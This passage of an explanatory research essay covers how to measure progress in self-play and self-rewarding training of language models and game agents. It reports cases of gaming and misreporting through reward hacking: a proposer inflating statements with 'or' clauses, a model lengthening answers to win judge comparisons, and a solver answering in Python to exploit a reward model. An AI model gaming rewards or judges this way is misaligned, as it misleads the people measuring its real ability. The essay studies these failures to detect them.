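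Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". The share of such statements rose from under 10% in the original problems to more than 80%, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more solvable problems to train on but proved fewer of the original statements, so a count of useful training tasks would have been a misleading measure of progress.

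The Guide had a modest effect on the final result. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the statements each method would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is only just large enough to take seriously. Both versions did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

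Removing the Guide and hiding the unsolved statements from the proposer together eliminated the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The test made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Freezing the proposer kept its statements from degenerating, but the solver soon learned to prove most of them, and the results were worse than with a trained proposer and no Guide.

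The solver could also cause the proposer to stall. When the solver was trained with a different learning algorithm, its entropy collapsed, and it proved most statements either every time or never. The proposer received no reward for either kind of statement, so it stopped learning. The failure looks like a problem with the proposer, although it began in the solver.

These results fit those of Pu and colleagues. Lean's compiler already strictly checks answers, so bad statements slowed learning but did not destroy it. In the Python runs without a gate, nothing stopped false or ambiguous answers from entering the training set.

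The main measure in the Lean experiment counts a statement as solved if any attempt so far has proved it. This total can never fall, so it can't reveal forgetting. To check for forgetting, the researchers also tracked success within eight fresh attempts, which rose steadily. The total can also rise simply because the model makes more attempts. The small model eventually proved more statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts each, but by then it had trained on the same statements for about 200 rounds of eight attempts.

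### Comparisons by a judge

Open-ended tasks such as writing advice have no checkable answer, so developers often let another language model pick the better of two answers. Self-rewarding training made this way of comparing generations well known. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and others at Meta used it to train three generations of a 70-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as judge, the second generation won about 56% of its comparisons with the first, and the third won about 48% against the second. Each lost roughly one in eight, and the rest were ties. On a public benchmark, the three generations' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were about 10%, 15% and 20%.

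Over the same three generations, the average answer more than doubled in length, and judges often favour longer answers. Suppose each generation writes answers 20% longer than the last, and the judge prefers the longer answer 60% of the time. After ten generations, the answers are about six times as long, and every new model has beaten its predecessor. Matches between distant generations may not expose the problem, because if the judge's preference grows with the difference in length, the matrix will look like steady progress.

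In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to beat answers from its own starting version, with another language model as judge. They measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a fixed reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

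| Training step | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| 300 | 47.8% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 49.2% | 33.1% |

The raw win rate rose by almost 16 points, but none of the gain remained after correcting for answer length. The training program gave no reward to an answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, but the model could still pad its answers considerably within that limit. The model may still have improved somewhat, since its score on MT-Bench, a different judged test, rose from 7.84 to 8.05. Training against a varied pool of other models raised the length-controlled rate to 38.0%, so some of that method's gain remained after the correction.

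Ties can also keep an improved model's win rate below 50%. Kuba and colleagues report that their self-play models won about 40% of comparisons with the base model. This was an improvement, because they counted ties separately and the base model won only a third of its comparisons with itself.

Using the same judge for training and testing hides any weakness in the judge that the model has learned to exploit. In some of Kuba and colleagues' experiments, one reward model gave higher scores to answers containing Python code, and the solver learned to answer most requests in Python even when code was no help. Scores from that reward model would have shown progress, but a person reading a few answers would have seen the problem at once. Adding a score for the quality of each exchange kept later runs from degenerating in this way.

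Switching to a second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons chosen to mislead them through length, formatting or a confident tone. Without instructions on what to look for, their average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini chose correctly in only 24% of the length cases. Giving the judges a written list of criteria raised the averages to between 64% and 84%. Because the cases were deliberately misleading, these figures don't show how often the judges err on ordinary answers. There were also only 50 cases of each type.

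A team comparing generations should show judges each pair of answers in both orders, report length-controlled results and include at least one judge that was not used in training. Some prompts should have answers that a program or an expert can check.

One could extend the solver-proposer grid to self-rewarding models by having judges from several generations score the same pairs of answers. If only the latest judge prefers the latest answers, the model's preferences may have changed without its answers improving. Agreement among the judges would still be weak evidence of improvement, because they all descend from the same model.

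## Has the run stalled, or has it reached its limit?

A run's recent checkpoints can be level with one another in long matches for several reasons. The policy may already play optimally. The network may be too small, or the search too shallow, for stronger play. The optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights during training, may have stopped changing the policy. The policy may have nothing more to learn from playing its current opponents, or an acceptance rule may be rejecting checkpoints that are stronger.

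*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) documents a plateau of this kind in an AlphaZero-style program trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors. With 400 searches per move, three late checkpoints had ratings of 2,710, 2,714 and 2,658. Each rating came from 100 games, so the margin of error was about 50 points. Braun got firmer evidence from a later continuation, testing the program 28 times over 9.2 hours. The average rating was only 3 points higher in the second half than in the first.

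### Distance from optimal play

In a solved game, a team can measure how far a plateau lies from perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones fixed its rating at 0. Each training run climbed from random play to a plateau, and an agent that levelled off far below 0 had stalled. The best agents matched MoHex over 128 games, which is too few to rule out a gap of about 50 Elo points.

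Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, made the same check in Connect Four. Ratings rose with network size, then flattened within 10 points of a perfect solver's rating. The first player can always force a win in Connect Four, so a perfect agent that starts half the games scores only 50% against the solver. A 10-point gap means a score of 48.6%, or about 97% in the games the agent starts.

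Games against a perfect opponent are a poor way to rate weak agents. Several of Neumann and Gros's agents never beat a perfect solver, so their ratings were minus infinity. To rate these agents, Neumann and Gros made weaker versions of the solver by adding randomness to its moves.

A solver can also check individual moves. If each of the last five checkpoints gives up a win or a draw in about 40 of 1,000 solver-labelled positions from a mixed collection, the run has levelled off with mistakes still to correct. This test covers positions that a match against the solver may never reach.

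Full-size chess has no solver, and no available test can prove that a policy is optimal in a game this large. A stronger outside program can still show that a policy is not optimal. Braun's final model, for example, reached 3,251 points with 100,000 searches per move, about 400 below the top of the Stockfish scale used to rate it. A successful best response also rules out optimal play, because it puts a lower bound on exploitability.

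### Larger networks and more search

Neumann and Gros found a simple rule for how strength grows with network size. If agents *i* and *j* have networks with *N*ᵢ and *N*ⱼ parameters, the expected score of *i* is

1/(1 + (*N*ⱼ/*N*ᵢ)^0.88)

in Connect Four, with almost the same exponent in Pentago, a game about lining up five pieces on a rotating board. An agent with twice as many parameters therefore scores about 65%. The rule holds only when both agents have trained until they stop improving, and it breaks down near perfect play.

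A team can therefore test a stalled run by training a larger network to its own plateau and matching it against the smaller one. If the larger network clearly wins, stronger play was still possible and the smaller network's size was probably the limit. Neumann and Gros suspect that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had this problem, because both training curves end in long stretches with little improvement. If the Connect Four and Pentago results carry over, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better with the same training compute. Whether they do is very uncertain, since Go and chess are much larger games and the networks had a different design. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such scaling rules let a team choose the best network size for its computing budget in advance.

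The result is harder to interpret when a larger network does not win. Braun enlarged the chess network without changing its predictions and continued training. The larger network matched the smaller one but did not clearly beat it. The continued training was short, and a network that starts from the smaller one's predictions may also keep playing like it, so the smaller network's size may still have been limiting its play.

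In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents of many sizes on two single-player games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared the rewards that pairs of agents earned in the same test environments and treated each comparison as a match. The resulting Elo ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. Small runs predicted the ratings of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but average reward was much harder to predict. In self-play, a run that falls well below such a forecast may have stalled.

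The best network size in Craftax generally grew with the computing budget, but over one range it shrank. So a larger network that doesn't help at one budget can still help at a bigger one. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such scaling laws in every environment.

A larger search budget is easier to test because it needs no further training. Braun's chess model rose from 1,658 points without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, and the last tenfold increase still added 137 points. Jones found that a larger search could substantially strengthen a Hex agent after training had finished. If more search improves play, the agent was not playing optimally at the smaller budget, but training may still be unable to build the added strength into the network.

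In one of Braun's tests, a frozen network with 600 searches chose the same move as it did with 10,000 searches in only 72.4% of positions, so deeper search would have changed many of the moves that the network learned to imitate. Braun then gave more search to positions that seemed to need it. This brought the training targets closer to those of a deep search, but the resulting players were 60 to 100 points weaker than those from ordinary training. A team therefore has to train with deeper search to find out whether it would end a plateau.

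### An optimiser that no longer moves the policy

There is less evidence on this cause. A team can start by comparing the action probabilities of successive checkpoints in a fixed set of situations. If the probabilities barely differ, the gradient norm and the learning rate, which scales each step, help explain why.

In Braun's run, the learning rate fell from 0.10 to about 0.027. The average gradient norm rose above 1, and the program clipped larger gradients to that limit. Late steps were therefore smaller than early ones, by a factor of almost four when gradients were at the limit, but the weights were still changing. Those changes may not have been useful, since noise in the data also produces gradients.

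A more direct test is to continue training two copies of the checkpoint, one at the old learning rate and one at a higher rate. The higher rate may make play worse at first, so the team should lower it again before the final matches. If that copy is then stronger than the other, the old learning rate was limiting the run.

Sometimes the optimiser works, but its changes never reach the network that plays the training games. Braun's program copied new weights into a faster version of the network to play these games. The copying software reported success, but the fast network's move probabilities were badly wrong. On 516 positions, their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's was about 1.05, compared with 0.0012 after the repair. Checking that the two networks give the same output takes minutes and should come before any change to the learning rate.

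### Opponents that teach nothing new

Sampling opponents evenly from all past versions of the learner wastes games on those too weak or too strong to teach it much, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

*Search Self-play* (2025) trained a language model, the solver, to answer questions from a frozen proposer. The solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, while its scores on two held-out tests rose and then fell. The solver had learned the proposer's questions and begun to overfit to them. Training the proposer and solver together gave better average results.

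The team can measure the policy's win rate against each training opponent. If the policy beats nearly all of them 98% of the time, it needs harder opponents. Close results are less informative, because evenly matched opponents may still repeat the same few tactics. In that case, the team has to train the policy against different opponents and see whether it improves.

Training against a wider range of opponents doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, agents that trained against earlier checkpoints did slightly worse than agents that trained against the current policy. Against the strongest scripted player, their win rate was 40.6% compared with 43.5% using PPO, and 28.8% compared with 32.5% using another algorithm. With the second algorithm, even agents that trained only against that scripted player had a win rate of just 29.9%. The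 paper's explanation is that the current policy gets stronger along with the learner, while a pool of old checkpoints puts less pressure on the learner to improve.

### Branching experiments

All these suspected causes can be tested by branching the run.

1. Copy the latest checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state and the stored training games.
2. Continue one copy with the old settings as a control.
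3. Change one factor in each of the other copies, such as the opponent pool, learning rate, amount of exploration or network size.
4. Train every branch for the same number of games, with several random seeds.
5. Play the results against the same held-out opponents and against the original checkpoint.

A larger network uses more compute per game. The first comparison shows whether size helps, but that branch also needs a comparison at equal total compute to show whether the improvement justifies the extra compute.

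The control matters because extra training may help regardless of the change being tested. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, agents with and without the new reward both became stronger than the policy they had started from. A team that trained only the branch with the new reward would have credited the reward with the whole improvement. As a placebo, the researchers also shuffled the reward's values so that they no longer matched the play. Over five seeds per condition, neither the real nor the shuffled reward differed much from a baseline of the same scale, though the intervals were wide.

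*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) continued training a strong 9 × 9 Go program in three separate branches. The program had already taken about 1,060 GPU-hours to train and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. One branch continued ordinary AlphaZero training, another started games from stored positions, and the third concentrated on positions where the program still made mistakes. The third branch won 78.2% of its games against the KataGo network, give or take 2.5 points, and significantly outperformed the other two. The original network had therefore not reached the limit of its size, since changing the positions it practiced on was enough to improve it.

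Detecting small effects takes many matches. Braun tested a rule for stopping searches early by starting several branches from the same checkpoint, optimiser state and stored games. The two early-stopping settings differed from the control by −1.7 and +4.2 Elo points, each with a standard error of about 10. The experiment could rule out a large effect but not one of 15 points.

Branches also need a common rating scale. When comparing two opponent pools in badminton, Ding combined matches within each branch with matches against a shared set of opponents.

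Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that act together. A larger network may not help until it also trains against more varied opponents, while the old network may be too small to learn from those opponents. If neither change helps alone, another branch should test both together.

### Improvements that the run never finds or never accepts

A run with a strict promotion gate can look stalled because the gate keeps rejecting slightly stronger candidates. A promotion rule can also accept a weaker network. Braun's program at first used training losses to determine when to switch to a larger network, and it promoted one that was about 270 Elo points weaker. Braun replaced this rule with matches.

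*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to distinguish a failure to generate improvements from a failure to recognise them. It studies agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model) while the model stays fixed. The theory does not cover self-play, so using it to diagnose a self-play run is an analogy.

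Cai and colleagues define reachability as the probability that one attempt produces a modification that meets two requirements. It must add at least λ to the average reward through tasks that the current agent fails, and it may change the expected reward by at most δ on average on tasks that the agent already solves.

1. Generate many modifications independently from the same starting point.
2. Test the current agent and every valid modification on new tasks, including modifications that the acceptance rule rejected.
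3. Calculate a confidence interval for each modification's gain on failed tasks and its change on solved ones.
4. Count the modifications whose whole intervals meet the requirements. Their share of all attempts, minus an allowance for the limited sample, is the lower bound on reachability.
5. Count those whose intervals leave it possible that they meet the requirements. Their share, plus the same allowance, is the upper bound.

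A low upper bound means the agent rarely generates good modifications. A high lower bound, together with confirmed improvements that the rule rejected, suggests that the rule requires more evidence than its tests provide. If the bounds are far apart, the cause remains unknown.

The paper illustrates the diagnosis on DS-1000, a set of programming problems, with 288 attempted modifications. Judging by average results on new tasks, about 95 met the requirements, but the acceptance rule passed only two. The other 93 or so were not necessarily real improvements, because the averages came from three runs per task and the requirements were λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.50. Under the paper's theory, those values guarantee an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

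The better evidence is a single rejected modification. In the original validation, its estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the lower end of the interval was 0.038. The rule rejected it because 48 validation tasks were too few to be sure that the gain met the requirement. Further tests supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on the new tasks.

An acceptance rule can also create a ceiling. Suppose an agent solves 95% of its tasks. If the rule allows changes of 0.10 and treats every candidate as if it could lose that much on the solved tasks, the possible overall loss is 0.095. Fixing every failure would add only 0.05, so no candidate can pass. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses could still accept an improvement.

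A team could repeat the next stage of self-play training ten times from the current best checkpoint, with different seeds. It would then play each result against that checkpoint for 10,000 games, and against older opponents to check for forgetting. If seven of the ten are better but the gate rejects them all, the problem is the gate. With seven successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of producing a better candidate is 35% to 93%. If none of the ten is better, that chance could still be as high as 31%.

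The analogy is limited because Cai and colleagues assume a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, a candidate may beat the current checkpoint by exploiting one weakness but do worse against all other opponents, so the longer matches also need to include held-out opponents.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the last five checkpoints of a run, C36 to C40, break even against each other in long matches. The game is symmetric and has no draws, and the run has no promotion gate. The team trains a new attacker against the frozen C40, and the attacker wins 70% of the games. The team then continues training from C40 in two branches, with five seeds each. The control branch keeps the recent opponents, and the other uses a broader pool. Neither pool contains any of the held-out opponents. The team trains new attackers against every policy, using the same training budget.

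| Policy | Wins against held-out opponents | Wins against C40 | New attacker's wins against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C40 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Control branch, average | 50% | 51% | 70% |
| Broader branch, average | 57% | 54% | 62% |

The broader branch beats its matching control on the held-out test for all five seeds. If the pool made no difference, that would happen about 3% of the time.

C40 does not play optimally, because an equilibrium policy would lose no more than half its games to any attacker. The attacker's success alone does not explain the plateau, since a network that was too small would also have weaknesses. But the broader branch improved, while the control gained almost nothing from the same amount of extra training, which suggests that the opponents caused the plateau. Both branches used the same network, search and learning rate, so none of these had made further progress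 impossible.

The result does not show which part of the broader pool helped. Playing older checkpoints may have restored forgotten skills, or new styles may have exposed weaknesses that the recent opponents never attacked. Training separate branches, each with only one kind of added opponent, could distinguish these explanations. The team also did not try a higher learning rate, which might have ended the plateau too.

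If the run had a promotion gate, the gate could also be faulty. It might have rejected small gains in the control but passed larger ones in the broader branch. Replaying the rejected candidates in longer matches would show whether it did.

The network's size may become the next limit. Attackers still win 62% of their games against the broader branch, so that branch has room to improve. If it levels off as well, the team can train a larger network against the same broader pool.
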